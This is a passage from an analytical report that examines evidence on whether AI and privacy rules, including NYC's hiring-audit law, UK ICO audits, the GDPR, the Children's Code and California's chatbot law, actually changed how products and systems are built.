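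Some audits use no data from real applicants. An auditor may use test data when there is too little historical data, and the city sets no requirements for how to produce the test data. About one report in six used test data, and in at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit of random scores meets the requirement to calculate a ratio but provides no information about the tool.

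Auditors also have little need to examine the software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. The required figures concern outcomes, so an auditor can calculate them from a spreadsheet of applicants and results. For the hiring tool with the postcode problem, these figures would reveal more than a fairness policy, but an engineer couldn't tell from them which input causes the difference.

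The best evidence of whether engineering changed would be two audits of the same tool in consecutive years. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the new reports reused data from the same period as the old ones, and the reports did not identify the version of the tool. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, the vendor might have retrained the model, but the employer might equally have had different applicants or the auditor chosen different data.

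### The Comptroller checks the city

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting Group, reports that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. DCI conducts bias audits, so it gains from stricter enforcement.

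The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving matters such as audit quality, auditor independence and how companies posted the results. No proceeding has established these as violations, but the gap shows that the number of violations on record depended heavily on how carefully officials read the documents.

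All 32 companies had already published audits, because the city took their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The review therefore left out the much larger group that had published none, for which it is hard to tell who was complying. Timko and Schmidt report that the department sees no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is narrowly true, but it would also be true if hundreds of employers were ignoring the law, because a department that waits for complaints is unlikely to find them.

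The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. It promised to consult the city's technology office and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools, which would be its first step beyond reading published summaries. It declined to create a process for finding unreported violations or to fully investigate the potential breaches the Comptroller had identified.

The city has since become a more assertive regulator. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Sam Levine, a former senior Federal Trade Commission official. It also lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. More staff would help with the silent employers only if the department looks for them.

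### Britain's recruitment audits: 296 recommendations

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO, the UK's data protection authority, carried out voluntary audits of companies that supply hiring tools. ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports 296 recommendations. The companies accepted all of them, 97% in full and 3% in part.

This acceptance rate is impressive but hard to interpret. The companies volunteered, so the worst suppliers probably stayed away. Companies that accepted a recommendation were also only promising to act on it, and some recommendations required only a document. According to Doyle Clayton's *Recruiting the right AI*, the largest group concerned privacy management frameworks, closely followed by impact assessments and risk management. A supplier could carry out many of these without changing its software.

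The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed privacy and technical staff, and read design documents and system specifications. The published method does not include running the tools on test applicants. Even so, the auditors found several faults in how the systems worked:

- some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics;
- some guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from a name, and suppliers then used the guess to check for bias;
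- one company promised to delete profiles after a year but restarted the clock whenever it updated them, so it kept most of its database indefinitely.

The last of these is a clear gap between what a privacy notice said and what the system did, and the auditors found it without testing the software. Auditors can therefore learn a lot by asking engineers detailed questions, if they know what to ask and the engineers answer honestly.

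Fixing any of these faults would require a design change, such as removing a search filter or correcting the deletion rule. The report doesn't link individual recommendations to later versions of a product, so readers can't count how many changed a system. The ICO followed up with some companies that had significant outstanding risks, reviewed their evidence, and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" its advice. This is better evidence than acceptance alone, but the companies may not have finished the fixes. The ICO had closed its case on Snap's chatbot after a revised assessment.

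In the announcement that accompanied the report, the ICO went further than these findings and presented the intervention as leading to better data protection for job seekers (ICO, 2024). This may well be true, but the published figures measure suppliers' agreement, not how many candidates a tool now treats differently.

Several suppliers had already made design changes of their own. They tested for adverse impact, often with the same four-fifths threshold used in America, and then removed or reduced the weight of data points that disadvantaged a group. One collected no more than ten years of job history. A by-design duty should produce measures like these, and the UK GDPR had applied to the suppliers for years. But a company selling to large employers also has commercial reasons to avoid a discrimination scandal, and the audits did not examine which reason came first.

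New York bars auditors from using inferred race or sex, and Britain's ICO considers such guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias well. Both positions are reasonable, but they leave suppliers dependent on what candidates choose to disclose, which is why so many of New York's audits have gaps. The AI Act's permission to use sensitive data for detecting bias could therefore matter more to an engineer than another reporting duty.

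### Governments' records of their own systems

Public bodies' registers have much the same weakness, even though a government can order its own departments to report. In Britain, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of what a tool does, how staff use it and what risks it carries. The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for its departments, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records in January 2025. More have appeared since, but without a full list of the tools in use, the increase could reflect better reporting or more use of AI.

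Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is more directly connected to design. Before a federal department puts an automated decision system into use, it answers a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which places the system at one of four levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

The department can lower the risk score by describing its safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the score. A raw score of 55% would put a system at level three, but the deduction lowers it to about 47%, which is level two, where a human decision is no longer required. Some mitigation points are awarded for having a documented process, so a document can determine whether engineers have to build in a human decision. Counting published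 assessments would not reveal this, because a reader has to compare each score with the system the department built.

The United States set firmer requirements for federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget gave them a year to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Under the previous administration's similar rules, agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses of AI by December 2024 and classified 227 of them as affecting rights or safety.

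That second figure depends on the agencies' own judgement. An agency can decide in writing that a system on the list of presumed high-impact uses is not high-impact, for instance because an official makes the actual decision. A low count might mean that an agency uses AI mostly for routine office work, or that it reads the definition narrowly. The American rules are the most likely of the three to change a system because they require testing, but the agency tests its own tool, and the inventory does not show whether the test led to any change.

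New York's experience suggests that such inventories can be quite incomplete. State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli found in 2025 that the state's technology office still had no inventory of AI systems more than a year after issuing an AI policy, according to Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025). The policy also left agencies to decide for themselves which uses were responsible. New York City publishes an annual list, which reached a record length in March 2026, but Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the list relies on agencies to declare their own tools.

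### Who decides on coverage, and who examines the system

| Programme | What the count measures | Who decides whether a system is covered | Who examines the system | What a high count would prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Posted audits and notices | The employer | An auditor, usually through outcomes | Many employers accept that the law covers them and publish figures |
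| UK recruitment audits | Accepted recommendations | The regulator, among suppliers that volunteer | The regulator, through documents and interviews | Suppliers agree to make improvements |
| UK transparency records | Published records | Mostly the department | Nobody outside the department, as a rule | Departments disclose their tools |
| Canada's impact assessment | Published assessments | Mostly the department | The department, with outside review at higher risk levels | Departments complete the questionnaire |
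| US minimum practices | Uses listed and classified as high-impact | The agency | The agency, through its own tests | Agencies admit that the stricter rules apply |

A low count is nearly impossible to interpret when organisations decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. The zeros on the scorecards of frontier AI developers are similarly hard to interpret. A high count is easier to interpret, but in every programme in the table it would mainly show that organisations had produced documents. The British audits came closest to examining the systems themselves and produced the most specific list of faults, although the auditors only read about the tools and asked questions.

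The AI Act will have part of this problem from December 2027, because there will be no record of providers that decide their systems fall outside the listed uses. But providers that claim an exemption for a listed use must register, so authorities will have a list of them, which New York never had.

They will also be able to question the vendor. New York regulates only the employer, so officials have to work out from thousands of careers pages who might be using a tool. A vendor of ranking software knows which employers bought it and which version each one runs. With that customer list, an inspector could count how many deployers were required to comply and how many did, and could test one copy of the software instead of reading a summary from each employer.

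## Measurements of products before and after the rules

Websites, phone apps and public chatbots are open to anyone, so researchers can test them without asking the company for access. If they run the same test before and after a rule takes effect, they can see whether the product changed without relying on the company's documents.

Most of this evidence concerns the GDPR, and the largest studies cover 2017 to 2020. Though dated, they are still the fullest record of what happened to products when a by-design duty took effect. They measure the effect of the whole regulation rather than that of Article 25, the by-design duty, alone. A website operator that dropped a tracking company in May 2018 may have been responding to Article 25, the consent rules, or the size of the fines.

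### Telling a law's effect from a trend

A before-and-after comparison can mislead when what it measures was already changing. Economists often deal with this by adding a comparison group that the law does not cover, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose researchers count the trackers (pieces of software that record what visitors do) on the average website in the EU and elsewhere.

| Invented example | Trackers before the law | Trackers after the law | Change |
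|---|---|---|---|
| EU websites | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Other websites | 30 | 40 | +10 |

EU websites went from 20 trackers per site before the law to 24 after it, while websites in the comparison group went from 30 to 40. The difference-in-differences method assumes that without the law, EU websites would also have added ten trackers and reached 30. They have 24, so the estimated effect is six fewer trackers per site, or 20%. The EU figures alone would suggest that the law failed, and comparing the groups only after the law would overstate its effect, because the gap of 16 was already ten before the law.

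The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the law. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in the months before the law. The comparison also fails if the law affects non-EU websites. Suppose their owners each removed two trackers because they wanted one version of their site worldwide. Without the law, non-EU websites would then have reached 42 trackers and EU websites 32, so the true effect would be eight trackers, not six.

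### Websites dropped outside companies, then added them back

Websites rely on outside companies, or vendors, to show advertisements, measure audiences and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018. Their software opened each home page as if from France and recorded every vendor the browser contacted.

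In the week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors fell 14.9%, from 14.5 to 12.4. About three-quarters of that fall happened within days of the deadline, which is hard to explain except by the law. The average was back at its old level by the end of the year, but the number of advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6% below its starting point after an initial fall of 24%.

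Johnson and colleagues had no comparison group, so their long-run figure mixes the law's effect with the industry's growth. They decided against using websites outside the EU because those sites must also obey the GDPR when they target European users and might treat all visitors the same way. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline, and at that pace ordinary growth would explain only a small part of the rebound. Most of the rebound looks like websites adding vendors back or replacing them. The websites had little reason to fear a penalty, since EU regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

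The scanning software never clicked a consent banner, which could also distort the count. Borovits and colleagues cite web measurements in which tracking changed substantially after visitors answered the banner, so a scan that ignores banners can understate tracking. If websites had only made their vendors wait for a click on "accept", the count would have fallen even though no vendor had lost a customer. Johnson and colleagues looked for this pattern and found almost no sign of it in 2018, partly because many sites loaded their vendors without waiting for an answer.

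In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) followed 294 publishers from May 2017 to December 2019 and compared those subject to the GDPR with others outside the EU. Tracking increased in both groups, but less in the EU. They estimate that the law left each publisher with about four fewer trackers than it would otherwise have had, a reduction of 14.79%.

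This suggests that an effect can last even while the total rises, as in the invented example. The two studies disagree about which trackers were most affected. Miller and colleagues found the clearest reduction in trackers that collect and share personal data, but only a limited effect on advertising trackers, where Johnson and colleagues saw the most persistent fall. The studies covered different websites and categorized trackers differently, which may explain the disagreement. Spillover also remains a problem because some of the non-EU publishers probably changed their sites in response to the GDPR, which would make Miller and colleagues' estimate too low.

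Both studies are good evidence that the GDPR led some websites to remove trackers, which is a design change. But the overall change was modest. At the end of 2018, the median website in Johnson and colleagues' sample still contacted ten outside companies before the visitor had agreed to anything.

### Companies stored less data

The GDPR's data minimisation principle should also affect what data companies keep, which outsiders cannot see by visiting a website. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) instead used customer usage records from a large cloud computing provider. Their sample of 37,304 firms includes manufacturers, retailers and insurers as well as software companies.

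The study compared firms that used data centres only in Europe with firms that used them only in the United States. This comparison excludes multinationals and makes spillovers less likely than among websites. The study also matched firms by industry and by how much they had used the cloud before the law. The two groups followed similar trends until May 2018 and then diverged. Two years later, EU firms stored on average 25.7% less data than comparable American firms and did 15.4% less computing.

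The fall in storage is larger than the overall drop in website vendors in 2018, but the records measure only the quantity of data. They don't distinguish a bank that deleted old customer files from a factory that deleted machine readings. They also don't show whether engineers changed a product to collect less or someone cleared out an archive once. Firms could also have moved files to their own servers or to another provider. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by separately examining firms with a single cloud provider and start-ups, which tend to have no servers of their own, and found similar results.

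They estimate that the law made data 22% more expensive for firms to use, through requirements such as stricter security and answering people's requests. Cost is therefore a plausible reason for the reduction. A firm that deletes files because they have become too expensive to keep still does what the minimisation principle requires, even if Article 25 played no part in its decision.

### Apps kept their trackers and often ignored the answer

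The results for phone apps were worse. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) compared about 960,000 Android apps from 2017 with about a million from early 2020, all from the UK version of Google's app store. The median app contained the web addresses of nine tracking services in 2017 and 11 in 2020, and the share of apps with at least one such address rose from 88.4% to 91.4%. But in children's apps, the median number of tracking companies fell from six to five.

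Kollnig and colleagues used static analysis, which means searching an app's code without running it. This is fast enough for a million apps, but it finds trackers that the app may never switch on and misses any that it downloads later. It also does not show whether an app waits for consent. If a developer kept the tracking code but added a proper consent screen, the count would miss that design change. The researchers did not claim to measure the law's effect. They had no comparison group, and only about a third of the 2017 apps were still in the store by 2020. They can still rule out a large general fall in trackers.

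Researchers can answer the question about consent with dynamic analysis, which means running an app and recording what it sends. Morel, Santos and colleagues (2026) did this in *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* for 576 popular Android apps that use the advertising industry's standard system for requesting consent. They used software to answer the consent banners in several ways, including refusing everything, and checked whether the apps sent the advertising ID, a code unique to each phone that lets companies build a profile of its owner.

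About two-thirds of the apps (66.2%) shared the ID without consent. Of the apps tested during the banner stage, 55.3% sent it before the user had answered. In 15 apps, the banner saved the user's choice only if they consented, so users who refused saw the same question at every launch.

Refusing did not stop the tracking in most of these apps. The share of popular apps with the standard system has roughly doubled, from 6.6% in a 2023 study to 12.85%, so counting banners alone would suggest steady progress. IAB Europe, the industry body behind the system, tightened it after Belgium's data protection authority found it unlawful in 2022. The newer version no longer lets companies create advertising profiles without consent, but Morel and colleagues show that apps often did not apply this change in practice. These are potential violations, since no authority has ruled on the individual apps.

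Such mismatches are also common outside Android banners. *SoK* (Pan, LaChance and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 290 papers on privacy policies, labels and notices. In 62 of them, researchers compared these documents with what the software did and commonly found inconsistencies on every kind of platform. In one study of virtual reality apps, about 70% of data flows were not properly disclosed. In another, which followed Android apps over several years, mismatches increased.

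Only 15 of the papers compared software directly with the law. An app can match its privacy policy and still break the law, for instance if the policy says that the app tracks people who refuse. An app can also break its own policy in a harmless way. The larger group of studies is therefore strong evidence that privacy documents don't reliably describe products, but weaker evidence about how many products are illegal.

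### The Children's Code and default settings

Britain tried a more specific approach for children. The ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code, explains what data protection law requires of online services that children are likely to use, including setting privacy to high by default. It took full effect in September 2021 after a one-year transition.

Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes they had announced to protect children since 2017. He found 128, of which 42 came in 2021, more than in any other year. He sorted them by how they work:

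- 63 applied by default, such as private accounts for teenagers;
- 37 were tools that a parent or child has to switch on;
- 21 gave information;
- seven offered support, such as ways to report abuse.

Nearly half the changes therefore altered how the product works for a child who never changes the settings. The timing also fits the code. TikTok made the accounts of under-16s private in January 2021, and Instagram did the same for new accounts in July, a few weeks before the deadline. A study that began measuring in September would have missed both changes.

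Wood thinks it reasonable to conclude that regulation drove the changes. He is a former deputy commissioner of the ICO, which wrote the code, but he lists every change, so readers can check his count. Its main weakness is that it relies on the companies' announcements. Only eight of the 50 companies he asked for more information replied. The count also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a new private-by-default setting, and it has no comparison group. American politicians and journalists were also pressing the same companies about teenagers in 2021. Some changes clearly had other causes. In April 2024, for example, Snap switched off a feature that ranked users' friendships, after reports that it made children anxious.

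The trend has since reversed at the largest companies. Wood's second count, described in LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety and privacy* (2026), covers 108 changes on 70 platforms between 2024 and 2026. Tools such as parental controls had become the largest category at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. 5Rights Foundation's *Regulation is making digital spaces safer for children* reports that changes by default were still the most common on other social media, gaming and AI services.

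Part of this has an innocent explanation. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, suggests that the four large companies had already built their main defaults, while newer ones were still catching up. Once a company has made teenagers' accounts private, it has no need to make that change again. But she also points out that parental controls are easier to announce and harder to verify, and that a parent has to find a tool, understand it and turn it on. In the safety engineers' order, parental controls are therefore closer to a warning than to a safer design.

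Many of the recent default measures are age checks, which 46 of the 70 platforms now have in some form. Eleven platforms still rely only on asking users their age. The UK's Online Safety Act is stricter about age checks than the Children's Code, because it requires many services to use "highly effective" ones. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) assesses how these services have responded. According to YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children*, Ofcom found that among children whom services asked to prove their age, the share who encountered a highly effective check rose from 25% in July 2025, when the duty began, to 43% in January 2026.

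That is a fast rise for six months, and it measures what children encountered rather than what companies announced. It doesn't show how many children the checks stopped. Posos Devrani cites an early study by Internet Matters, a British child safety organisation, in which almost half of children thought age checks were easy to bypass and about a third said they had done so. More than a quarter of parents had let their children bypass the checks.

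### Default passwords and marks on AI images

Since 29 April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required any password on a new connected product, such as a camera or a router, to be unique to that device or chosen by the user. This ban on default passwords is specific enough that a tester can check compliance by buying two cameras of the same model and seeing whether "admin" opens both.

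The ban on default passwords is easy to test, but there seems to be no public count of the devices on sale in Britain that broke it before and after that date, so its effect is not yet proven. Such a count would need to start well before the British deadline. The British government had asked manufacturers to stop using default passwords in 2018, in a voluntary code, and California had banned them from 2020, so a company that sold worldwide may have changed its products years earlier. Scanning the internet for badly protected devices would not replace the count, because the law applies to new sales and people keep routers for years.

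A 2025 study provides a baseline for the AI Act's duty to mark synthetic output. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% adequately marked their images in a way that software could detect. The study took place more than a year before the duty began in August 2026, so the providers that marked their images adequately did so voluntarily or in preparation, and the other 62% were not breaking the duty.

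A fair repeat of the study has only just become possible, because providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. It should use the same 50 services where they still exist and count those that have closed or left the EU separately. Otherwise the share of marked images could rise only because providers that didn't mark their images had gone. Even then, a rise could not be attributed to the AI Act alone, because China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and an image service that adds a mark for one market may well keep it on everywhere.

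### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support, changed quickly in 2025, but several causes arrived together, so it is hard to tell which one drove the changes. California's SB 243, which has applied to these chatbots since 1 January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

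Character.AI and OpenAI both made safety changes after families sued them and before California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025. In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, whose chatbots he had been using. That December, the company introduced a separate model for teenagers and a notice after an hour of use. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a week after the parents of a 16-year-old sued it over his death.

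Character.AI's largest change came after SB 243 was signed. On 29 October, the company announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 on 25 November. The law did not require this. It allows minors to keep using companion chatbots, with reminders and safeguards, so a company that only wanted to comply could have added a three-hour timer. The prospect of further damages claims explains the withdrawal of the main feature for minors better than the text of the statute does. The two explanations overlap, though, because SB 243 lets people sue operators that break it, and a bill can influence a company before it becomes law.

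In his second report, as Posos Devrani summarises it, Wood found it unclear what had driven AI companies' recent safety changes. He thought that American court cases and state laws might both have contributed. British and European rules for children are a less likely cause, because the Children's Code has not been updated for AI and some chatbots may fall outside the Online Safety Act.

The statute's own effect would be easiest to see in its most arbitrary detail, the three-hour interval. A tester could register as a 15-year-old and keep a conversation going for longer than that. If chatbots that had never interrupted users began doing so at exactly that interval in January 2026, the law would be the only sensible explanation.

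### Does a specific rule work better?

The GDPR and the Children's Code offer the closest thing to a direct comparison, because the code spells out for children what the GDPR already required in general terms. Since 2018, Article 25 has required that personal data not reach an unlimited audience unless the person acts. Yet the large platforms mostly waited until 2021 to make teenagers' accounts private, after a regulator had told them what the duty meant for a child's account and set a deadline. This supports Rubinstein and Good's view that Article 25 needs regulators to name concrete measures, though public pressure in 2021 may also have contributed to the change.

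Consent for tracking is a counterexample. The rule that an app must ask before it reads an advertising ID is quite specific, and researchers can test compliance in minutes, yet more than half of the apps that Morel and colleagues tested at that stage broke it. One likely reason is money. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which the price of an advertisement fell by about half when the advertiser could not recognise the visitor. By contrast, a unique password costs a camera maker little more than a printed label. The chance of a penalty also matters. A specific rule makes a breach easier to prove, but somebody still has to look for it, and an authority can hardly bring a case against every small game in an app store.

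Specific rules can also discourage companies from doing more than the rules require. Under the Online Safety Act, a service that follows Ofcom's codes counts as having met its legal duty, and Posos Devrani argues that this turns the codes into "ceilings rather than floors". She wants Parliament to remove the provision. Bamberger and Mulligan's account of precise rules points to the same problem. The harmonised standards under the AI Act will create a similar presumption of compliance.

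Specific rules probably look better than they are because their effects are easier to measure. An outsider can see and count private accounts, missing passwords or marks on images. Demirer and colleagues found a fall in stored data under the GDPR's general duties that was larger than most of the changes on websites, but detecting it required a cloud provider's billing records.

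## What developers report and what they build

Billing records and website scans can show that a system changed, but not what its developers intended. To find that out, researchers have asked developers about their work and, much less often, watched them write code. In surveys, most developers say that they regularly protect personal data and that the GDPR has made a difference at work. But when researchers gave professional programmers privacy-sensitive tasks and read their code, almost nine in ten solutions fell short of the GDPR.

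### A survey of 156 developers

Ayalon, Toch and colleagues (2026), in *From Regulation to Engineering*, analysed answers that 156 American developers gave between March and June 2020, about two years after the GDPR took effect. They wanted to know whether a law affects developers' work directly or by first changing the "organisational privacy climate", meaning what developers believe their employer expects of them on privacy. In the second case, developers would come to share what they see as their employer's attitude and build differently.

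The developers rated statements on five-point scales. The researchers analysed the ratings with structural equation modelling, which combines related answers into a few underlying factors and estimates how strongly each factor predicts another.

| Link in the model | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Perceived importance of the GDPR → reported privacy practices | 0.695 |
| Perceived importance of the GDPR → privacy climate | 0.456 |
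| Privacy climate → developers' attitudes | 0.414 |
| Developers' attitudes → reported privacy practices | 0.353 |
| Perceived importance of the GDPR → developers' attitudes | 0.135, not significant |
| Privacy climate → reported privacy practices | 0.019, not significant |

A coefficient of 0.695 means that a developer who scores one standard deviation higher on the importance of the GDPR tends to score about 0.7 standard deviations higher on reported practices, if the other factors stay the same. The strength of the indirect path is the product of its three links, 0.456 × 0.414 × 0.353, or about 0.067. It is statistically significant, and the researchers make it their main finding, but it is less than a tenth as strong as the direct path.

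The direct link is probably weaker than it looks. To measure how important developers found the GDPR, the researchers asked them to rate statements such as "Since the GDPR, we are collecting less personal information", and asked whether they had learned new privacy techniques because of it. These items are partly about practice, so someone who agrees with them will naturally report more privacy practices a few questions later. Some of the correlation therefore comes from asking about similar things twice.

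Only 55% of the developers agreed that they had been collecting less personal data since the GDPR, the lowest agreement with any statement about the law's effects. While 38% said they did not collect as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later, 43% said they did, which is close to the opposite of data minimisation. Developers who reported more protective practices also tended to report this one. Some may have agreed with whatever the questionnaire stated, but both answers can also be true, since a company can carefully encrypt data that it had no reason to collect.

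Ayalon and colleagues left the question on excessive collection out of the final model because it describes the reverse of a privacy practice. They also dropped one on storing data on particular hardware. That left two questions on restricting access, one on anonymising data and one on encrypting it in transit. The 0.695 therefore mostly reflects security and access practices, and is not evidence that developers who take the GDPR seriously build products that collect less data.

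Ayalon and colleagues acknowledge several limits. All the developers lived in the United States, and only about 30% worked for organisations operating in Europe. Developers who care about privacy may have been more willing to finish the survey, although the invitation did not mention privacy. Each developer answered only once, so the data cannot show which factor came first, and what developers report may differ from what they build. The survey also found that whether an employer operated in Europe had no significant effect on reported practices. This is only weak evidence against a legal explanation, because just 45 respondents had such an employer.

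### Company culture and the people who translate

Prybylo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 362 members of software teams in 23 countries. According to Ayalon and colleagues' summary, privacy practices depended mainly on the organisation's culture and less on the law of the region where the team worked.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the strong direct link in the American survey, because the two studies measured different things. Prybylo and colleagues compared legal regimes, while Ayalon and colleagues measured how important each developer thought one law was. A programmer in Texas whose employer runs GDPR training every year would probably rate the law as very important, even if it never applied to the product. Company culture may therefore partly shape how important developers think a law is.

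Prybylo and colleagues also found that having a chief privacy officer was associated with greater confidence in the company's privacy measures, but not with better privacy outcomes. This challenges Bamberger and Mulligan's argument that privacy officers can use an open-ended law to change products, but doesn't refute it. Bamberger and Mulligan studied officers with real influence, while a survey like this also includes officers who have little more than the title.

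Interview studies help explain why a law that developers know about may still not affect the code they write. Iwaya and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 practitioners in nine countries and found that awareness of privacy had grown since the GDPR, but privacy work remained largely unstructured, especially where managers gave it little support. Klymenko and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 privacy professionals and found that lawyers and developers had no shared understanding of what "technical measures", which Article 25 of the GDPR requires, meant in practice. Companies relied on "Go-Betweens", the researchers' term for people who know enough law and engineering to turn the phrase into tasks developers can carry out.

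Their influence has limits. Kilhoffer and colleagues studied privacy engineers who do this job in large organisations. *I need to learn better searching tactics for privacy policy laws* (Horstmann, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the engineers produced usable technical guidance, but that their employers' priorities often limited them to baseline compliance. Small companies and volunteer projects may have nobody in this role. In a survey by Franke and colleagues (2024), open-source developers listed vague requirements among the difficulties with the GDPR that they mentioned most.

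Developers may also overestimate what they know. In the American survey, 65% said they were familiar with the GDPR's principles. Alhazmi and Arachchilage (2021), in *I'm all Ears!*, gave developers the outline of an online health service and asked how they would build six of the principles into it. Many did not know the principles, and those who did often lacked the techniques to apply them. Participants generally put working features ahead of privacy. Only three participants were from Europe, so European developers might have done better.

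### Thirty programmers and a health app

Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, went a step further and had developers write the code. They paid 30 software professionals €315 each to come to a laboratory in Germany for up to five hours and work on a prototype health app. Patients used the app to book appointments, and doctors could ask them for access to their records. After a warm-up exercise on the backup system, everyone received three tasks that raised a GDPR problem:

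1. Delete the account of a user who has asked to leave. The user's data is also in the backups.
2. Finish a search function with which doctors can look up past treatments for a disease. The simplest version gives every doctor access to every patient's records.
3. Build a function that emails advertisements to all users, who have not agreed to receive any.

The search task shows how small the difference between a lawful and an unlawful feature can be. The developer had to write a database query that found patients with a given disease and displayed their records or medication. The developer could comply by adding a filter that limited doctors to their own patients, or by using the app's existing permission system. The researchers gave partial credit to a version that hid patients' names but still searched everybody's medical data.

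One experiment randomly assigned ten developers to each of three groups. The first group's instructions did not mention privacy. The second group was asked for a solution that complied with privacy rules. The third group got the same request and could also chat with a certified data protection officer while they worked.

The abstract reports that 79 of the 90 solutions did not comply. It also gives 3, 6 and 8 compliant attempts for the three groups, a total of 17, which would leave only 73 failures. The full paper shows that the numbers differ because the group figures include six solutions that complied only in part, while the total of 79 counts them as failures.

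| Group (30 possible solutions each) | Fully compliant | Partly compliant | Figure in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy not mentioned | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Asked to comply | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Asked to comply, with an expert available | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 11 | 6 | 17 |

The 79 also include tasks that people never finished, so not all of them are working features that break the law. But in the advertising task, none of the 13 developers who got the emails to send checked for consent. Two others wrote a consent check but ran out of time before the feature worked.

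### What the prompt and the expert changed

The number of fully compliant solutions rose from one to three when participants were asked to comply, but with ten people in a group that difference could easily be chance. The group with the expert produced seven. The three groups produced similar numbers of working solutions across all four exercises (28, 28 and 30), so there is no sign that those who paid more attention to privacy got less done.

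Only four of the ten developers who could ask the expert did so. Three of these four wrote five of the group's seven compliant solutions. The six who never asked produced the other two, out of a possible 18, which was hardly better than the group that had no expert. Asking may not explain the difference, because the developers chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been the more careful programmers.

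The developers mostly asked for confirmation. One asked whether a departing user's data also had to be deleted from the backups, was told yes, and deleted it. Another asked whether it was acceptable to send the advertisements once to everybody, with a link to opt out of later ones. The second developer, who used the chat most, thanked the expert and added "sorry for bugging you so much lately", which gave the paper its title.

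The others stayed silent for various reasons. Some were afraid of asking too much or did not know what to ask. Some thought they needed no help, and one wanted to get the tasks done and admitted to perhaps being too lazy. One claimed not to have noticed the chat, but the screen recording showed this person reading the instructions and clicking on the chat window. Four said afterwards that they should have used the expert more. A company that appoints a data protection officer and waits for developers to get in touch may therefore hear from fewer than half of them, and perhaps not from those who most need advice.

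Ignorance explains only part of the failure, because many developers could identify the problem once somebody raised it but had not solved it. In interviews after the session, 28 of the 30 developers said that patient data should not be open to every doctor, but only six had fully prevented it. Twenty-two named consent as the key to the advertising task, and two had built it. Ten said that the deletion had to cover the backups, and two of them had done that. Some of this is hindsight, because the interviewer was asking specifically about privacy.

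Part of the explanation is that the developers did not see the problem as theirs. Ten pointed to flaws already in the app and regarded them as somebody else's responsibility. Eight took the app's existing privacy features as their guide and assumed that these were lawful. Relying on what was there helped in the search task, which had the most compliant solutions. Five developers solved it by reusing the app's permission system. The app had no consent system to reuse for advertisements, so developers would have had to write one.

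This may be the study's most useful result for anyone drafting a by-design duty. Developers under time pressure tend to copy what the codebase already does, so a company that builds a consent function early makes the lawful version the easy option for later developers. The design duty in Article 25 starts at about the time a company would have to build that function.

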